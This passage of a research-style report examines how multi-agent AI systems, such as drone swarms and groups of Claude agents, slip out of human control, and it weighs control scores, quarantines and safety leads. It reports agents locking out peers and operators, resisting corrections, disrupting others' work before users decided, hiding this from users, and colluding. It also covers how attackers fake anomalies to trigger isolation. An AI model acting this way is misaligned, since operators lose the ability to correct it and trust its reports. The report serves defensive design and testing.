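The *Control Quality Score* combines this with five other measures. These cover how well agents interpret instructions, how much corrections change their behaviour, how closely their beliefs match the operator's, how much of their allowance for irreversible actions remains, and how recently they synchronised with the operator. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

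Control Quality Score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆).

Using the minimum prevents good results from hiding a bad one. If only three of eight drones passed and the other five measures were all 0.95, the average would be 0.85, which counts as normal on Sahoo's scale, but the minimum would be 0.375.

The overall score determines how much freedom the drones keep. This is how the scheme would treat a group of eight if no other measure was lower:

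| Drones that pass | Swarm Coherence Score | Below the 0.7 alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.875 | No | Normal operations |
| 6 | 0.75 | No | Extra monitoring |
| 5 | 0.625 | Yes | Extra monitoring |
| 4 | 0.5 | Yes | Reversible actions only |
| 3 | 0.375 | Yes | Explicit permission for each action |

The third loss alerts the commander but doesn't by itself restrict the drones any further. Sahoo's procedure for isolating severed drones also starts when the score falls below a threshold. If that threshold is also 0.7, two drones could be severed without starting the procedure.

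### What the scores can miss

The Swarm Coherence Score weights every drone equally, but some may matter far more than others. Suppose one drone relays the radio signal for the other seven. If it stops obeying but keeps relaying, the score is 0.875 and the mission counts as normal. If it then blocks the signal, no probe gets through and the score drops to zero in one step. Agents can gain this kind of power during a task, as they did in Anthropic's experiment by locking one another out. A better score would give more weight to an agent whose loss would cut off others.

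Every drone could also pass its own test while the group resisted correction. Each advertising agent would pass a test with the other turned off, because the failure appeared only when both could act. Probing all the drones during a mission is more realistic than testing them alone, but a harmless probe gives them little reason to compete or to worry about what a peer will do. Sahoo expects agents to ignore minor corrections before they resist major ones. An agent that weighed what it would lose by complying might instead obey minor corrections and still resist major ones, because it loses almost nothing by turning a sensor but could lose a great deal by abandoning its task.

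In Sahoo's own scenario, one drone moved only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. It had not carried out its latest order properly, yet the Swarm Coherence Score stayed at 1.0. Sahoo does not say how far a drone may depart from its orders before it counts as a failure. The overall score still fell to 0.58 because other measures registered the problem, so combining several measures has some value even if one of them is too lenient.

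A threshold expressed as a share also allows more losses in a larger group. The alert comes at the third loss in a group of eight drones but at the 31st in a group of 100, where 30 uncontrolled drones could do serious harm even while the other 70 obeyed.

Sahoo acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the measures against real data. Without calibration, radio interference could cause frequent false alerts. If each healthy drone in a group of eight independently fails 10% of probes because of interference, about 4% of rounds will trigger a false alert, and about 19% will trigger at least extra monitoring. An operator who probed every minute would get a false alert roughly every 26 minutes. A lower threshold would reduce false alerts but delay real ones.

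Sahoo names two further limitations that would make this worse. The measures add to the work of an operator who may already be overloaded, and an enemy could deliberately lower the scores so that the system restricts healthy drones. In such an attack, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance", the scores would fall even though the drones were as obedient as before.

### Temporary and lasting loss

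Some losses of control end without intervention. The drone that holds an order for verification will obey once it has confirmed the sender. Many of the truces between Claude agents included a request for a person, giving people a chance to retake control. In a cascade among agents like these, people might lose control of the group for minutes and then regain it.

If an agent disables its peers' accounts out of suspicion and later decides the peers were innocent, the accounts stay disabled until someone with enough access restores them. Shutting down the only agent that still has that access may make the lockout permanent. People can avoid this by keeping a separate administrator account that the agents can't change.

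Loss of control is also more likely to last if an agent doubts the operator's identity. Each new order to stand down may then look like another attempt at deception, so repeating it won't help. The operator needs another way to prove their identity, or a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Drones have to land when their batteries run out, but software agents can run for as long as someone supplies computing power.

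Even agents that stop and ask for help need someone to answer. Self-driving cars generally stop and ask when they are unsure, the engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) after the San Francisco power cut. He blamed the disruption on an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. But many asked for confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog and delayed some answers.

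The cars had deferred to people, who could not respond fast enough to get them all moving. No car had acted against another or refused an order. Some stopped taxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Stanford CIS notes that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

The same could happen to the drones. If all eight stop and ask for help at once, and the operator needs a minute for each, the last one waits eight minutes. In a group of 21, the average wait would be 11 minutes, far longer than the three-minute limit for resets to stop the cascade in the earlier example. Stopping is safer than fighting, but people regain control only as fast as they can answer the drones' requests.

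How long a loss of control must last to matter depends on what the agents can do in the meantime. Ten minutes may do little harm to a software team that can restore an earlier version of its work. Operators of the Iberian grid had only seconds to respond, and an armed drone could do irreversible harm even faster.

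## Designs that stop the loop, and what they cost

An operator may have only minutes or seconds to regain control once agents have locked people out, so most proposals are meant to stop a defensive cascade before that point. Each sacrifices something, usually speed, the operator's attention or the agents' freedom to protect themselves. The table lists the designs by the step in the cascade that each would interrupt.

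| Link | Design | Tested on AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion leads to defence | Report the anomaly and wait | No, but in related tests agents often didn't wait |
| Suspicion leads to defence | Safety lead with a written specification | Yes, in cooperative teams |
| Defence blocks correction | Response levels enforced from outside | No |
| Defences alarm other peers | Telling agents that others share the workspace | Yes, with a small effect |
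| Defences alarm other peers | Published status labels | No |
| Defences alarm other peers | Cap on exclusions | No, but server clusters use one |
| The whole group escapes control | Shared budget, isolation and recovery | No |
| The whole group escapes control | Short quarantine until a person decides | Only automatic exclusion, without the time limit or the person |

### Report the anomaly and wait

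Sahoo's central remedy in *The Controllability Trap* is to let only the operator, or a coordinating agent with the operator's explicit authorisation, raise an agent's defences. An agent that notices an anomaly in a peer reports it to the operator and leaves its own defences unchanged. In the drone example, the two neighbours would report the false sightings and keep accepting route changes as usual. The order to turn back would take effect at once, and the other five drones would see nothing odd.

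The rule would work even if agents sometimes broke it. In the earlier calculation for eight drones, the reproduction number fell from 1.05 to about 0.1 when observers hardened only 5% of the time after flagging a peer. If every drone watched every other and the rates stayed the same, the reproduction number would not reach 1 until the group had 68 members.

But the rule, taken literally, might stop a drone from discarding data it knows to be false. A more workable version would let agents discount a peer's claims but not change how they treat orders. A drone could then ignore reports of vehicles on an empty road and still turn back when ordered to.

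Agents may also report a problem and then act anyway. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed something already in use, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. An agent that couldn't finish without disrupting that use was supposed to explain the conflict and let its user decide. In runs where agents reported the conflict, they interfered before the user had decided 66% of the time and stopped to wait only 19% of the time. One agent shut down a working program to free up a processor, started its own job and told its user only that the job was running.

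These agents were trying to get a resource and were not acting on suspicion of a peer, so the figures don't predict how often they would break Sahoo's rule. The test environment also let them run commands without approval. Still, the results suggest that an instruction to report is not enough unless something else makes the agent wait.

Agents might not report. Almost none of those involved in the Hugging Face attack considered alerting a person, and some thought they had no way to do so. A report-first rule therefore needs a channel that every agent knows about and that a suspect peer can't block.

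### What the reports do to the operator

If eight healthy agents make 56 judgements per round and 5% of these are false alarms, as in the earlier example, their operator receives an average of 2.8 false reports per round. If there is one round a minute and the operator needs a minute to read each report, 108 reports would be unread after an hour. A group of 21 agents would send 21 false reports per round on average.

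Sorting reports by suspect has limited benefit, because an average of 2.4 of the eight healthy drones are still accused by at least one peer each round. Requiring two accusers reduces this to 0.36, or about one healthy drone every three rounds. But the operator would then never hear about a fault that only one peer could see, such as a false report from behind a ridge. The reduction would also be smaller if the drones ran copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

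Another option is to have fewer agents check each peer. If only three check each drone, the group makes 24 judgements and sends 1.2 false reports per round. Having fewer observers also lowers the reproduction number, but it makes a fault more likely to go unnoticed.

*Risks and controls for multi agent systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, recommends setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. When reports exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people to judge the serious ones. The paper also suggests planting known faults among the reports to measure how many the reviewers catch. This check matters because reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing true ones, and in the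 earlier example about five out of six flagged agents were healthy.

Even an operator with little to oversee may be slow to step in. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure a model's work, before an owner intervened. The harm was trivial, but nothing in the set-up would have alerted the owner any sooner to a more dangerous exchange.

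### Giving one agent responsibility

Sahoo's rule allows an authorised coordinator to make the decision instead of the operator, which would reduce the operator's workload. A single coordinator that judged the other seven drones would make seven judgements per round instead of 56, which would reduce false alarms from 2.8 to 0.35 per round.

Some experimental evidence supports giving one agent this kind of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had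 sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would have brought the average to $1,445.

Single agents mostly put safety first, while teams often saved money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6, so using a stronger model didn't make the team safer.

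The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. In one, the manager made a programmer the safety lead for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification and gave it to everyone before dividing up the work. Across the five models, the safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points and the specification raised it by 15. Only the combination worked reliably, and it raised the share by 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only with some models.

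In one unsuccessful version, which closely resembled a report-first rule, programmers who noticed a safety problem had to report it to the manager, who decided what to do. This probably failed because the programmers rarely noticed one. Each worked on one part of the program, and teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did. Differences in testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it explained 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

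The results were weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Combining a safety lead with a specification again worked best, but with Opus 4.6 the team was still 8 points behind the single agent. All the teams were cooperative and ran on Claude, so the study doesn't show how a safety lead would handle a peer that seemed hostile.

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents did too little about a danger because each left it to the others, whereas agents in a defensive cascade do too much. A rule that forbids agents to defend themselves could make them even more passive. A named lead might help with both problems, because one agent would have a duty to look for trouble and the rest would have no authority to retaliate.

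Naming a leader isn't always enough. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, and in one version made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The games were about as bad as those from groups without a leader. The test measured the games' quality, not safety, but it suggests that a leader's duties matter more than its title.

A coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it wrongly decides that seven healthy drones are compromised, it can isolate them all at once, without any chain of alarms. In their survey of security research, Yang and colleagues say designers should consider attackers who control the coordinator or the defence system itself. Anderson recommends running monitors on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family, so that a single flaw is less likely to affect both.

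### Limits that an agent can't argue with

Designers can also accept that agents will sometimes become defensive, and work to prevent those defences from blocking correction. The simplest way is to withhold the necessary powers. An agent that can't change passwords or revoke accounts can't lock out its operator, however suspicious it is of a peer. But it also can't do legitimate administrative work that requires those powers, or shut out a real intruder by itself. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many recent designs enforce such boundaries in the surrounding software instead of relying on instructions to the model.

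Sahoo's scheme tightens these limits as human control weakens. Its Control Quality Score, which equals the lowest of six measures, determines which of five levels applies.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue under routine monitoring |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more checks and test instructions |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only, and synchronise with the operator before starting anything new |
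| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Preserve themselves and hold position, with permission for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

Separate software has to impose these restrictions so that an agent can't reason its way around them. Below 0.4, for instance, the software takes tools away from the agent instead of telling it not to use them.

This limits what a hardened agent can do but doesn't make it obey. A drone at the third level can still delay an order for verification and keep circling, since circling is reversible. The fourth level may encourage the loop, because it allows self-preservation and a suspicious drone could treat its defences as self-preservation. The rules would have to specify whether self-preservation covers protection from peers or only from hazards such as collisions.

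The levels can also restrict agents that have done nothing wrong. When the score fell to 0.58 in Sahoo's scenario, the scheme restricted all eight drones to reversible actions for about five minutes, although the false sensor data had misled only three of them. That may be acceptable on a surveillance mission, but if the eight agents were running a hospital's systems, restricting them all could do more harm than the fault.

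### Making peers less alarming

The fourth premise fails if other agents don't see a hardened agent as a threat. One approach is to tell agents in advance who else is at work. Anthropic didn't report trying this with the Claude agents that fought over a software project.

Xie and colleagues tested a weaker notice in *ClashBench*, telling agents that they were working in a shared space and asking them to avoid affecting existing work. Agents deliberately interfered in 57% of runs without this notice and in 50% with it. They recognised the conflict about as often in both cases, so failing to notice it wasn't the main problem. Telling agents that they were authorised to stop other programs raised interference by about eight percentage points.

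The notice didn't include who owned the other work, what it was for or how to settle a conflict. For three agents, a better notice might state that each has a different target language, that none may remove another's access, and that they should stop and ask their users if the targets conflict. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such practices, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to cooperate. Agents could also use a forum to collude, as they did with the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

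A peer's behaviour is less alarming if an official label explains it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, separates raising a suspicion from judging it. A monitoring agent that suspects a problem changes the suspect's status to "under-review" and gives a short reason. A coordinator compares this report with other alerts and the suspect's recent condition, and may question the suspect. The coordinator then returns the status to normal or changes it to quarantined or sandboxed, and everyone who follows the status feed sees the decision at the same time.

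If the drones had such labels, the other five would know that their neighbour had gone silent on the coordinator's orders, and they would have less reason to treat the silence as an attack. But peers might treat "under-review" as a finding of guilt, in which case the label could cause the alarm it is meant to prevent. Designers could avoid this by showing that status only to the coordinator and publishing the final decision. Agents also shouldn't be able to set their own labels, because a compromised drone could declare itself healthy.

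A cap on exclusions, like the one some server clusters use, would limit the damage when these measures fail. If a group of eight may exclude at most two members at a time, false alarms can't break it up completely. But the cap would also keep a third compromised drone in the group. An attacker could make two healthy drones look faulty, so that the group has no exclusions left for the drone the attacker controls.

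A percentage cap on exclusions also fails if agents can start new agents. A 10% cap allows 10 exclusions in a group of 100, but 20 if the members start 100 helpers that count as members. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that security claims assuming a fixed share of malicious agents mean little until someone defines who belongs to the group.

### Faked anomalies

Every design that isolates suspect agents lets an attacker remove healthy ones by faking signs of trouble. Sahoo calls this attack cascade induction. If isolation starts when the share of drones under control falls below 0.7, an attacker can trigger it in a group of eight by interfering with the replies of three. The system would then cut off three drones that had been working properly.

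Sahoo suggests varying the thresholds at random within approved limits, keeping them secret and including such attacks in tests before deployment. Random variation may do little in a small group. With eight drones, losing the third cuts the share under control from 0.75 to 0.625, so any threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 triggers isolation at that loss. In a group of 100, the same range would make the trigger vary between the 26th and the 36th loss, which would make it harder for both an attacker and the commander to predict.

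An attacker can also target the drones' beliefs. Sahoo's scheme includes a *belief reset*, in which an agent's confidence in a disputed judgement returns to a neutral level and the agent reconsiders the judgement using only operator-approved sources. An attacker could fake evidence that a reliable sensor is compromised and trigger a reset that erases correct information.

Isolating too many honest agents can leave a group under attack worse off than having no defense. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes a group of agents that pass one another their models' internal numerical states as well as text. A filter that checked the text rejected 33 of 65 corrupted contributions but also 89 of 188 honest ones. Under attack, the group answered 23% of questions exactly right without the filter and 20% with it. Another check, which looked for numerical states of unusual size, caught all 65 corrupted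 agents in each of two attacks and rejected no honest ones. But it suits only crude corruption, and the researchers chose its threshold after seeing the data.

Some defences also spread suspicion to an agent's neighbours. In *INFA-Guard* (2026), when an apparently healthy agent becomes much more likely to be infected, the system looks for the source and labels the agent's most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or infected. This makes sense for contagion, which usually comes from a neighbour. But in a defensive cascade, the most suspicious neighbour might be a healthy drone that had only raised its defences.

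### Limiting the damage and recovering the group

The remaining designs assume that some agents are already out of control. One limits how much harm the group can do before a person has to approve further actions. *The Controllability Trap* gives every action an irreversibility score from 0, for something like reading a database, to 1, for transmitting permission to fire a weapon. Each score counts against the agent's budget, and an agent that has used up its budget must stop and ask a person for a new one.

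In the worked scenario, each of the eight drones has a budget of 5.0, for a total of 40, but the group also has a shared limit of 25. Without the shared limit, the group could do more irreversible damage than the commander meant to allow, even if every drone stayed within its own budget. The limit averages about 3.1 per drone, and if five drones use their full budgets, nothing is left for the other three.

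A shared budget for irreversible actions gives an attacker another opening. Five compromised drones could use it up and leave the three uncompromised ones unable to take any irreversible action, even a useful one, without the commander's approval. The budget wouldn't slow the loop either, because ignoring a peer or holding an order is easy to undo and so uses almost none of the budget. It could limit lockouts if designers gave them a high irreversibility score, for example because an agent might disable the last account able to reverse them.

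If too few drones remain under control, Sahoo's recovery procedure begins, and it has four steps. First, the system sends test instructions to find out which drones are severed. It then isolates those drones by excluding them from communication or confining them to an area. Next, the other drones regroup under new settings that leave out the severed ones. Finally, people try to recover each severed drone, starting with the most dangerous, by contacting it directly, retrieving it physically or ordering it to shut down.

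The procedure requires a way to reach drones outside the shared network. A drone that waits to verify a test instruction before acting on it will look severed, even though it would obey once it had verified the instruction. If the system then excludes the drone from the only network it has, the operator can no longer prove to it that the orders are real. A separate radio link solves this but adds weight and cost, and people have to protect it too.

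The belief reset could help during the last step. In an earlier example, an agent that was 90% sure a peer was hostile was still 69% sure after a fairly reliable operator called the peer healthy. If a reset had first lowered the agent's belief to a neutral 50%, the operator's report would have lowered it to 20%. In Sahoo's scenario, a reset raises the stubborn drone's response to a later test instruction from 0.4 to 0.88, though these figures are only illustrative.

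A reset is less useful if the suspicion is also recorded in files that agents share. Gradient Institute describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. A false accusation in a shared file could survive a reset in the same way, because the agent would read it again. Jing and colleagues also conclude that shared memory makes it much harder to return a group to an earlier state. Yang and colleagues name recovery as one of the main gaps in research on defences.

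### Speed against restraint

Waiting for a person works well against a defensive cascade but badly against an infection, which keeps spreading during the wait. Suppose malicious instructions start in one of 64 agents and the number affected doubles every minute. If the operator takes five minutes to act, 32 agents are affected, whereas an automatic system that cuts off suspects after one minute has to deal with only two. Venkatesh and colleagues note that harmful influence can spread across a group within a single turn of interaction, which leaves no time to consult anyone.

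But cutting off suspects quickly on weak evidence is also how a defensive cascade grows. The system would need to distinguish contagion from a defensive cascade, and in the first minute both may look like several agents changing their behaviour at once. CASPIAN, Venkatesh and colleagues' monitoring system, can trace harmful influence to the agent where it began and the agents that amplified it, and it adds less than 1% to the running time. At least for contagion, this could allow a quick response aimed at one or two agents instead of every agent that looks odd. The method may miss a cascade in which agents stop listening to one another.

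A short quarantine is a possible compromise. The coordinator would stop the suspected agent from messaging its peers or changing shared systems, but the agent would keep its memory and still receive the operator's orders through a separate channel. The other agents would not change their own defences. The quarantine would end after a fixed time, say ten minutes, unless a person extended it.

Suppose that leaving a compromised agent connected for those ten minutes causes 10 units of harm, quarantining a healthy one causes 1, and permanently expelling a healthy one causes 20. For a suspect with a 16% chance of being compromised, the expected harm is 1.6 units if the group does nothing, 0.84 with quarantine and 16.8 with expulsion. Quarantine is better than doing nothing whenever the chance is above about 9%. A quick response to weak evidence can therefore make sense if it is easy to reverse.

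The hardest choice is what to do with a suspect agent if nobody has answered by the deadline. Releasing it automatically prevents a false alarm from becoming permanent, but returns the agent to the group even if it is infected. Keeping it in quarantine protects the group from an infected agent, but can make a false alarm permanent. The system could release agents that had only behaved oddly and hold those caught passing on malicious instructions. It could also release the suspect with fewer permissions until a person reviews the case.

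Agents probably shouldn't impose quarantines on one another. Xie and colleagues describe a run in which an agent paused another task's processes to free computing power, called this "less destructive" than stopping them, and later resumed them. The pause still affected work that depended on those processes. Xie and colleagues suspect from such cases that agents find it easier to justify actions that seem reversible, though they didn't measure how often this happens. If every drone could impose a ten-minute quarantine that seemed harmless, false alarms might quickly put much of the group in quarantine. A coordinator could count the quarantines and cap their number.

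### Compromising part of a group on purpose

Testing these designs means causing the problem they are supposed to stop. Sahoo's proposed test of a partly compromised swarm would do this. Gradient Institute recommends starting with a few agents in a closed environment and adding more as confidence grows. Testers would introduce faults such as delayed replies, contradictory results and missing agents, then record whether the group contained them, made them worse or recovered.

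Testers studying a defensive cascade would need to send corrections throughout the test, because a group can finish its task and still have become harder to stop. Running the same test with and without a design would show whether the design helped. Some runs should have no compromised agent, to measure how many healthy peers the group isolates.

Testers need many runs to find a rare failure. In the earlier model of eight drones, one hardened drone led to all eight hardening in 4% of cases, so testers would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. They would also have to compromise more than one drone at a time, since agents that ignore a single hardened peer may react strongly to three. There are 92 ways to choose one, two or three drones out of eight, and running each 74 times would take 6,808 missions. Developers could simulate that many if each was short. With real drones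 they would have to test a small sample, and an attacker might find a combination they had left out.
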